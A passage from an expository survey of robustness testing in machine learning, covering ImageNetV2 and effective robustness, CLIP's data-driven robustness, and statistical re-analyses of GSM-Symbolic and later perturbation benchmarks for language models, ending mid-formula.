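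ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality filter, unlike the Flickr candidates. A candidate that eight of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet photograph with the same score. In a simple version of the calculation, the fraction of the new test set that resembles the unfiltered candidates is 4/(*n* + 4), where *n* is the number of workers per picture. That is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

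When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to forty workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, about 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from the new pictures being harder to recognize. Classifiers perform badly on harder pictures, but the evidence that they fail on new pictures of equal difficulty is much weaker than the 11.7-point drop suggests.

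### Effective robustness

The straight line still needs explaining, and Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of it. Each photograph has a difficulty *t* and each classifier a skill *s*, and the chance of a correct label is Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

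Φ( (*s* − *m*) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse function, Φ⁻¹, to both sides makes the transformed accuracy a linear function of skill. Plotting classifiers' transformed accuracies on one test set against those on another therefore also gives a straight line. If the sets differ only in average difficulty, every classifier's transformed accuracy is lower on the harder set by the same amount.

A reduction of 0.36 fits ImageNetV2 quite well. It lowers the best classifier's accuracy from 82.9% to 72.2%, as observed, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 42%, compared with an observed 44%. It would lower an accuracy of 80% to 68.5% and one of 60% to 45.8%, so the same increase in difficulty takes about 11 points from the stronger classifier and 14 from the weaker one. Comparing raw drops in accuracy would make the stronger classifier look more robust, even though the two differ only in skill.

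Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, built this expectation into their measure. They define the *effective robustness* of a classifier *f* as

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed one, and β gives the accuracy that a standard classifier with the same baseline would have on the changed test. They estimated β from 78 classifiers that had trained only on ImageNet, without any special method for making them robust.

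Their example has two classifiers. The first goes from 80% to 75%, and the second from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly ahead after the change, but it has lost 14 points to the other's 5. Suppose that β is the ImageNetV2 line above. It predicts 68.6% for the first classifier, whose effective robustness is therefore +6.4 points. For the second it predicts 79.7%, which gives −3.7 points. (No classifier behind that line scored above 83%, so the second prediction is an extrapolation.)

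This measure is also less sensitive to the fault that Engstrom and colleagues found. Every classifier was tested on the same pictures, so if those pictures are unexpectedly hard, the line drops along with the scores.

A training method can raise effective robustness while making the classifier worse. One test scored each classifier on its worst frame in short runs of video frames that people can barely tell apart. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images that an algorithm has altered to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on this test. But among classifiers of one common design, accuracy on the worst frames averaged 8.5 points lower with adversarial training than without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also require a method to raise accuracy on the changed test itself.

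### Whether gains on corruptions carry over

Classifiers that resist artificial corruption do not reliably do well on newly collected photographs, so ImageNet-C is a poor substitute for ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Among the non-standard classifiers, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial alterations, the correlation was −0.05. Several classifiers did much better than expected on corrupted images but no better than expected on the new photographs.

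The transfer was sometimes better. Resistance to blur or to changes in brightness predicted natural robustness better than the average over all corruptions, although training on those two corruptions added little natural robustness. One method that trains on heavily distorted images gained 11.2 points of effective robustness on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Because transfer varies, a tester who cares about a particular natural change has to measure robustness to it directly.

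Training on one artificial distortion may not help with another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and Medina Temme (2018) found that networks trained on a distortion consistently beat people on that distortion but did extremely badly on other kinds. These networks would have looked better than human vision if the admissible family had included only the distortion they were trained on.

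### What varied training data contributes

Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception in Taori and colleagues' results, though the gains were modest. The best of the highly accurate classifiers gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while another, trained on 300 million images, gained none. Shrinking ImageNet's training set lowered accuracy but kept classifiers on the line, so the amount of data alone could not explain the gains.

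The effect became much larger in 2021 with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigated which of them mattered.

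Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one model on the captions and another on the ordinary class labels. Because the photographs were the same, any difference in robustness would have to come from the use of language. Both models lay roughly on the usual ImageNet line. The researchers then took about 15 million varied web images and replaced the captions with class labels found by simple text matching. Training on these labels without a language model matched CLIP's results on the same images. They concluded that the variety of the images was the main cause of robustness, and that captions help chiefly by making varied images easier to use.

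CLIP may be robust because its training data included pictures very similar to the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own training images do. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet classifiers of similar performance. Near-copies of the test pictures therefore can't fully explain CLIP's robustness, but the experiment doesn't show which features of a varied training collection help.

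The choice of baseline may also exaggerate CLIP's advantage. A classifier trained on ImageNet has an advantage on the original test because the images closely resemble its training data, and it loses some of that advantage on ImageNetV2, where the images are slightly different. CLIP learned from other images, so neither test closely matches its training data and it has no such advantage to lose. A fairer correction would use baseline scores on tests that resemble each model's own training images.

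### Where the straight line breaks down

Effective robustness makes sense only if baseline accuracy predicts accuracy after the change. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 models, including old methods that don't use neural networks. After they transformed the accuracies by Φ⁻¹, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy. Lines also fitted well for satellite images from later years and for small images obscured by artificial fog.

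Gaussian noise was an exception, and scans of breast tissue were a worse one, because a model's baseline score was almost useless for predicting its robustness on them. Models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that this spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs.

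The relation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the combination of noisy training data and many features irrelevant to the right answer can make models with higher baseline accuracy do worse after a change.

Choosing pictures for their difficulty bends the line relating accuracy on the original and new test sets. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that one version of ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but among stronger ones, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Tasks selected because one system fails them look harder than they are for its successors.

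In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), which covers models that learn from unlabelled images, the line fits re-collected photographs much better than other test images. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the re-collected set, ImageNetV2, but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, renditions and deliberately hard pictures. With a correlation of 0.6, ImageNet accuracy explains about 36% of the variation in accuracy on those pictures, so a classifier can be well above the line without any special robustness.

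Correcting for baseline accuracy can still change a conclusion. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests models on images altered to continuously varying degrees, and larger models had smaller drops in accuracy. Once the researchers controlled for baseline accuracy, the correlation between model size and accuracy on the altered images was −0.358 in one model family. The larger models had done better because they were more accurate to begin with, and size itself added no robustness.

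### People as the standard of comparison

A large drop in a model's accuracy is easier to interpret if people have taken the same test, since some damage makes an object unrecognizable to anyone. In 2018 Geirhos and Medina Temme found people more robust than three well-known networks under nearly all of twelve kinds of image damage. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Models now did better than people on 12 sets, and people were more robust on the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes. The size of the training set had the largest effect on the models' performance. However, people saw each image for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time.

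Equal accuracy did not mean equal mistakes. To compare mistakes, Geirhos and colleagues computed

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. People agreed with one another considerably more than they agreed with most models, so a model with a human-level score may still fail on images that people find easy.

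By 2025 ImageNet-C had become much less useful for testing the newest models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web images already include plenty of blur, noise and compression, so these corruptions are not new to a model trained on them. They designed six stranger distortions, again at five severities. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with stickers.

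Li and colleagues compared dozens of models with 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best model far outperformed the best person on three of the distortions and was about level on the other three, although people beat every model on the strongest version of one distortion, which breaks the image into bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues chose the best model separately for each condition, so the comparison doesn't show that any single model matches people across all conditions.

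Li and colleagues also checked that the distorted images could still be classified. Training a model on the same distortions raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on images with stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on images with vertical lines, so its earlier failures were not due to missing information. They ask developers not to train on LAION-C, because the score of a model trained on its distortions no longer measures how well the model handles unfamiliar ones.

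## School maths problems with new names and numbers

A school maths problem with new names and numbers can be compared with its original, unlike a new photograph in ImageNetV2. The best-known experiment of this kind led to the conclusion that language models do not really reason. Other researchers have since redone the statistics and rerun many of the models, and the evidence from new names and numbers now looks much weaker.

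### From one problem to fifty

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built *GSM-Symbolic* from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations. They picked 100 of its test problems at random and turned each into a template. In one problem, Sophie sets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, and the task is to find how many balls the tube held. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

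The template replaces the name, the relative and the numbers with variables. A program draws a name from a list, chooses "nephew", "cousin" or "brother", and draws each of the three counts from 5 to 100. It keeps only draws in which the toys total between 100 and 500 and the answer is between 85 and 200. In one variant, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238 toys, so the answer is 90.

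Each template produced 50 questions, making 5,000 in total, which formed 50 tests with one variant of every problem. Automated checks confirmed that the original numbers still led to the original answer. People read ten variants of each template, as well as any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Each of the 25 models received eight solved problems before each question. All but two models always chose the most probable next word, so repeating a question to them would nearly always produce the same answer.

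### The reported drops

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The last three columns come from versions of the templates with extra text.

| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
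| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Instruction-tuned models have had extra training in following requests. With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on average than they did on the original problems. Changing only the names had little effect on scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores also varied across the 50 tests, although every test required the same solution steps. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart.

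The extra clauses make a problem longer and also change the method needed to solve it. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes reduces the cost of the call to $24. Adding a second clause that takes 25% off any bill above $10 reduces it to $18.

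Arithmetic slips explain little of the drop in accuracy on these longer problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.3% of the individual equations Gemma 2 9B wrote were right on the ordinary variants, and 97.1% were right on variants with two more clauses. If a solution takes five equations, arithmetic slips alone would leave about 92% and 86% of answers correct. The actual scores were 79.1% and 41.8%, so the model must often have chosen the wrong steps. But GPT-4o lost only 7 points with two more clauses, and o1-preview lost none.

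The irrelevant remark caused the largest drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are a little smaller than average. Oliver has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's score fell the most, to 65.7 points below its score on the full GSM8K test. This drop is often quoted as "65%", but the model lost more than three quarters of its accuracy. These questions also had new names and numbers, so the effect of the remark alone is the difference from the second column of scores, which was 63 points for Phi-3-mini, 32 for GPT-4o and 15 for o1-preview.

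Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 hardly improved when shown eight solved variants of the same problem that left out the remark, though some weaker models improved greatly. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably cannot reason logically and instead reproduce solution steps from their training data.

### Why fifty variants are not fifty observations

A model that does not recognise that Sophie's problem calls for subtraction will get all fifty versions wrong. Because these errors share one cause, treating them as independent makes a result look far more certain than it is.

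A standard formula shows how much. With *n* templates and *m* variants of each, the questions are worth only as much as this number of unrelated ones:

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from some templates being harder than others. The spread of Gemma 2 9B's scores gives an estimate of ρ. If all templates were equally hard, chance would give the 50 tests a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual figure was 3.0, because the model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others. This gives ρ = 1 − (3.0/4.1)², or about 0.46. The 5,000 variants therefore provide about as much evidence about school problems in general as 210 unrelated questions would.

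A more serious limit is that each problem has only one original wording. If the original wordings were just another draw from the templates, their score would also have a standard deviation of 3 points and could land 5 or 6 points above the average by chance. A tester would need more problems to reduce this uncertainty, because more variants of the same problems would not help.

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their significance test, so the only uncertainty was in the average of the 50 tests, about 0.4 points. Gemma 2 9B's drop of 7.9 points is nearly nineteen times that. But the drop is only 2.6 times the spread of single tests, which is still unusual but far less decisive.

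In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) allowed for uncertainty in both scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, while one did significantly better. Taken together, the models showed weak evidence of a general drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues later accepted that the drops they had reported are not significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version of it, so there should be almost no chance variation to allow for.

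### The re-run with a mixed model

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again and analysed the answers question by question. They used a *mixed model*, a statistical method that estimates an overall effect while giving each group of related observations its own starting level. Here each template is a group:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *bV* + *u*ₜ

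In this equation, *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term *u*ₜ accounts for template *t* being easier or harder than average. The effect of interest is *b*, usually reported as the odds ratio *e*ᵇ. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the odds ratio was 0.23. On a template where phi-2 would get the original right 80% of the time, its odds on the original are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.23 gives odds of 0.92 to 1 on a variant, or a 48% chance of a correct answer.

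To see how much *b* depended on the choice of problems, they drew 100 templates at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each model and counted how often the effect changed sign.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop when tested individually. If there were no real drops, 20 tests at the 5% level would still produce about one false positive on average. After correction for multiple tests, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

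The other 12 models may also have got worse. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B lost 7.1 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. One hundred original problems are too few to confirm drops of this size, so for most models the experiment cannot distinguish a modest drop from none.

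The re-run also cast doubt on some of the published scores. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version both score 25.6% on the variants, although they score 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B both score 74.6% on the variants. In Długosz and colleagues' re-run, the Gemma pair scored 47.7% and 22.8%, and the Llama pair 47.4% and 69.9%. A copying error probably explains the identical scores. Two of the four significant results in Ivanova and colleagues' analysis, including the only improvement, depend on these entries.

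### Larger numbers and other prompts

The template based on Sophie's problem cannot produce the original problem, because it requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85, while the original has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this and estimated that Phi-3.5-mini had an 86.6% chance of doing all three sums correctly with numbers near the original ones, and an 82.1% chance with the template's numbers. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points that the model lost over all the templates. For Llama 3 8B, the same change in numbers made a difference of under one point.

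Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the range of numbers did not grow much. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets and found that those in the new versions clearly tend to be larger. The share of numbers at or below a given cutoff is up to 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

They then added a measure of this to the mixed model: the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question's text. Sophie's problem scores 5.1 and Valeria's 7.4. Each extra unit multiplied phi-2's odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so moving from Sophie's numbers to Valeria's would almost halve those odds.

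Four of the eight significant effects remained significant after accounting for number size: those for phi-2, the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the maths-trained Mathstral 7B and the base version of Llama 3 8B. Number size did not necessarily cause the effects that lost significance. For gemma-2b, the odds ratio changed only from 0.42 to 0.49, but the estimate was uncertain enough for this small change to make it non-significant.

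Długosz and colleagues also changed how the eight solved examples were written. One format reworded the solutions, and another set them out under headings for what is known and what to find. With two more, the model had to write a short Python program, which a computer ran, so the model no longer had to do the arithmetic. The table shows the percentage correct on the original problems and then on the variants.

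| Format of the examples | phi-2 | Gemma 2 9B, base | Llama 3 8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 60.0 → 39.7 | 69.0 → 61.1 | 55.0 → 47.4 |
| Reworded | 45.0 → 37.0 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 21.0 → 16.6 |
| With headings | 63.0 → 46.0 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 16.0 → 13.2 |
| Python | 63.0 → 66.6 | 68.0 → 65.8 | 48.0 → 55.1 |
| Python with headings | 66.0 → 63.8 | 68.0 → 67.9 | 49.0 → 49.9 |

For five of the eight models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, the drop was not significant in any of the four new formats. Phi-2's drop persisted in both prose formats but disappeared in both Python formats, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused it. Llama 3 8B's result is harder to interpret because rewording the examples lowered its score on the original problems by 34 points, far more than new names and numbers ever did, and it often gave no answer. Its drop in that format may be smaller only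 because its score was already so low.

Długosz and colleagues re-ran only the problems with new names and numbers, not the longer problems or those with irrelevant remarks. They also left out the four OpenAI models. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

### Is the irrelevant remark irrelevant?

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did worse, by a statistically significant margin, when irrelevant remarks were added. It is still unclear whether the remarks really leave the answer unchanged, because a reader may think that five small kiwis would not be mentioned unless they mattered.

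Mirzadeh and colleagues never released these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) rebuilt the test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a remark for each of 945 variants, and accuracy dropped by almost the same amounts as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the remarks and passed only the 117 questions where it judged that a reasonable solver would not use the remark in the calculation. For example, it accepted a 15% discount for buying at least 50 items when the customer bought fewer, but rejected a note that the same bags held 8 kg last season. On those 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

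This is good evidence that unclear questions caused much of the drop. But if language models tend to give irrelevant remarks too much weight, a model judging those remarks may do the same and discard the questions that expose the fault. Opus also judged the remarks, and its agreement with GPT-5.5 was modest (κ = 0.32). One judge kept 12% of the questions and the other kept 36%, though the drops disappeared either way. Having people solve the questions without the answer key would be a better check.

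Some of the 2024 errors are also hard to attribute to flaws in the question. One problem asks what Liam should pay *now* for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

### New stories around the same sums

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the numbers, the calculation and the answer but replaces the story, so a problem about a spreading infection might become one about a rumour. Because the numbers stay the same, the new problem can't be made harder by larger ones.

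Language models wrote the new stories either by working backwards from the solution or by changing the setting of the original question. A program rejected any version with different numbers, and another language model checked that the rest made sense. The researchers also removed versions that shared too many words with the original or with one another. Two people then reviewed every remaining question and rejected fewer than 3%.

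Before that review, Singh and colleagues filtered the questions for difficulty. Three older models tried each question, and if all three solved it, it was kept only if its wording was moderately similar to the original. The team applied the whole procedure to GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, a set of GSM8K problems changed in several ways. They tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which they count as 14 models. All 14 did significantly worse on the new stories. The table shows the average loss in percentage points compared with GSM8K. "Reasoning models" here are those trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

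| Questions | All 14 | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| New stories | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic with new stories | 8.3 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| GSM-Plus with new stories | 13.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 |

Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. Comparing one model at two levels of effort is a cleaner test. On GSM-Plus with new stories, raising GPT-5 from minimal to medium effort reduced its loss from 12.9 to 9.1 points, but the same change made almost no difference for GPT-5.1, which lost 18.5 and 18.4 points.

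The difficulty filter makes these drops look larger than they are. Suppose a model solves 95% of the originals and 95% of 100 new versions, so the stories have no effect. The three older models all solve the same 85 versions, and the tested model scores 98% on those and 78% on the other 15. If the filter keeps all 15 hard versions but only 30 of the easy ones, the tested model's score falls to 91.3%. Selection alone has produced a drop of 3.7 points, nearly as large as the 4.0 that Singh and colleagues measured. In their results, the strictest setting, which discards every version that all three older models solved, raised the average relative loss to about 28%. Putting the original problems through the same filter would show how much of the drop comes from selection.

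Human review also missed at least one kind of fault. In a version that Singh and colleagues give as an example of harder wording, Priya spends $1,100 on baskets and has 1% of her money left as change. She buys four fruit baskets at 25 cents each, and the rest are vegetable baskets at a dollar each. The intended answer is 1,088 vegetable baskets, which assumes that she started with $1,100. But according to the text she spent $1,100, so the correct answer is 1,099, and a careful reader who gives it is marked wrong.

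The newest models in any of these experiments are from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generations, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But the effect of new names and numbers had already become much smaller by then. GPT-5 at medium effort lost only 1.3 points on GSM-Symbolic, while some small models from 2024 lost 10 or more.

### Telling four causes apart

A model may do worse on a variant because it had memorized the original, the new numbers are harder, the variant is faulty, or the model's method is fragile. Only the last explanation supports Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion, and comparing results on originals and variants does not separate the four.

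Comparing the old problems with unpublished ones that are equally difficult and use equally large numbers isolates the effect of contamination. Wrong answers can provide more direct evidence. If a model gives 14 for Valeria's problem, it has probably remembered the answer to Sophie's. Singh and colleagues found such cases by accident, in faulty versions where the numbers had changed but models still gave the original answer. They also applied their method to three other benchmarks. Scores fell by about 5% on the oldest, hardly at all on a less used one from 2024, and not at all on one from late 2025. That pattern fits memorization but doesn't establish it, because there are only three benchmarks and they differ in many other ways.

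Testers can detect the effect of harder numbers by having a calculator or a Python program do the arithmetic, as was done with phi-2. Drawing the new numbers from the same range as the old ones would avoid this effect. To remove the effect of faulty variants, testers can recompute the drop using only the questions that human solvers answered as intended.

A fragile method is easiest to see when two new variants are compared with each other. Suppose a second version of Valeria's problem changes only her name. Neither version appeared in the original benchmark, the sums are identical, and if one version is valid, so is the other. A model that reliably solves one and reliably fails the other has a method that depends on something irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests with only the names changed come close to this comparison, and scores still varied from one set of names to another. Gemma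 2 9B also failed some renamed problems whose originals it had solved. These results are better evidence of fragility than the experiment's better-known average drops, but they concern models from 2024 and show only that the models' methods were unreliable, not that they had none.

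## Rewording, noise and distraction at rising severity

Rewording a task avoids the problem of larger numbers, but a synonym may alter the meaning, and a marking program may reject a right answer that the model has phrased in a new way. There is also no natural unit for how much a sentence has changed.

### Fifteen ways to disturb an exam question

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied fifteen perturbations, all intended to preserve the correct answer, to six multiple-choice benchmarks ranging from school science to graduate-level questions. Six corrupt the text, for example by adding typos, deleting common words such as "the" or inserting runs of spaces. Three surround the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. Three add material, such as a role for the model to play or an emotional plea, and three paraphrase the question.

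The table shows the average baseline score of two commercial models and how many points each lost under some of these changes.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 78.6 | 74.0 |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| A role to play | 1.0 | 4.0 |
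| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5's score held up under paraphrasing but fell under noise. GPT-5's score fell under both, but it ran with its reasoning turned down almost completely, so these figures probably understate what it can do. Each word had a 50% chance of being selected for misspelling, so the typos were heavy. The paraphrases may have been too easy, because GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a model's rewriting can standardize the language and make a question simpler.

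In the first version of the work, from March 2026, the largest drops were about 12 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 47.6% to 35.7% when five line breaks were added before and after the prompt.

To check that the questions still had the same answers, three experts compared originals with their noisier versions, and GPT-5 then judged 2,400 pairs. It found that the change had removed something essential in only five (0.2%), but it agreed with the experts only 94% of the time. Because GPT-5 approved nearly every pair, nearly all the disagreements would be pairs that it approved and the experts rejected, so the experts may have rejected about 6%. That many faulty questions could lower a model's score by several points without any fault in the model.

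Romanou and colleagues also ranked six downloadable models on each benchmark, and a single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases. Six models form fifteen pairs, and one swap between neighbours changes the order, so any given pair may swap places less often than that. The models' average baseline scores were also close, ranging from 46.9% to 58.4%, with three models within two points of one another.

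### How much of the variation comes from phrasing

A model's answers to a benchmark vary for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and the same question may be right in one wording and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of wordings in which the model answers question *i* correctly. Since each answer is simply right or wrong, the total variance splits into

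(variance of *p*ᵢ across the questions) + (average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ))

The first term reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second reflects how much the model's results on a single question vary with its wording. Suppose that out of 100 questions a model always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right in half of its wordings. It is right 70% of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 20 questions with mixed results contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so phrasing accounts for about 24% of the variance.

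In the experiment, phrasing accounted for about half of the variance for most of the downloadable models and for more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each wording only once and some answers would have changed on a second run. Guessing also raises the shares, because if a model guesses a different option for each wording, almost all of its variance counts as sensitivity to phrasing. This may be why the share was over half on GPQA, the hardest of the six benchmarks.

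A large share is also weak evidence of a large drop. In the example, the model could score 70% on every wording and get different questions wrong each time.

### New words and new grammar

Replacing words with synonyms seems to lower accuracy much more than rearranging grammar does. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and on two smaller benchmarks. They used a language model to reword each question in two ways, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by keeping the words but changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 points with synonyms and 1.64 points with changed sentence structure.

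Their own example casts doubt on the larger figure. A question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The reworded version changes this to "Ladder of necessities". It also changes two of the wrong options, "Homeostatic regulation" and "Expectancy-value", to "Equilibrium regulation" and "Anticipation-benefit". The original phrases are technical terms, and a student who knew them might well be puzzled by the replacements. The rewriting model was instructed to keep specialist vocabulary, but it did not do so here.

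Every model with a baseline score above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. The losses would be about this similar if the synonyms spoiled a fixed set of questions, but they could also come from a weakness the models share.

The order of the models hardly changed on MMLU, despite the large drop. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.98. Rankings are likely to change mainly when models have nearly equal scores. Baseline scores here ranged from 13% to 86%, so most models were too far apart to swap places.

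Larger models appeared to be less robust on MMLU, where the correlation between a model's size and its drop in performance was 0.84. On the other two benchmarks, a reading test and a set of clinical questions, the correlation was negative, so larger models lost less. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the task.

The MMLU result probably comes from measuring the drop in points, which again makes weak models look robust. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so a fairer comparison divides the drop by the accuracy that each model has above that level:

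| Model | Baseline score | Points lost to synonyms | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Measured this way, the largest model in each family loses less than the smallest. In the Gemma 3 family, the share stays between 18% and 20% from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. These figures are not evidence that size makes a model more fragile.

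### A curve instead of a single drop

Some studies have also varied the strength of the noise. When Romanou and colleagues added more and more typos, two mid-sized models declined fairly steadily, but extra line breaks had an irregular effect. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every fourth, third and then second word of legal questions, and not all three models did worse at each step.

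*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) is the most systematic attempt. It uses the 100 school maths problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had turned into templates, but keeps the original numbers. Each problem is altered by seven kinds of change, each at five levels. Six kinds should leave the answer the same: paraphrase, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding with relevant but unnecessary detail, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the right response is to say so.

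A language model wrote 5,673 versions, and 4,473 of them passed automatic checks. The first check confirms that the numbers in the problem are still there. For most of the answer-preserving families, a language model then tests whether the new text still implies the original, and a language-model judge confirms that any added material is irrelevant or unnecessary. Formatting changes need only the first check because every word stays in place. For the unanswerable questions, a judge confirms that no answer exists. Golsefid acknowledges that people should review a sample of these verdicts.

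The checks also correct the level of severity. A model asked for a drastic paraphrase may produce a mild one, so a program measures how far the text actually changed:

severity = 1 − 2*M*/*T*

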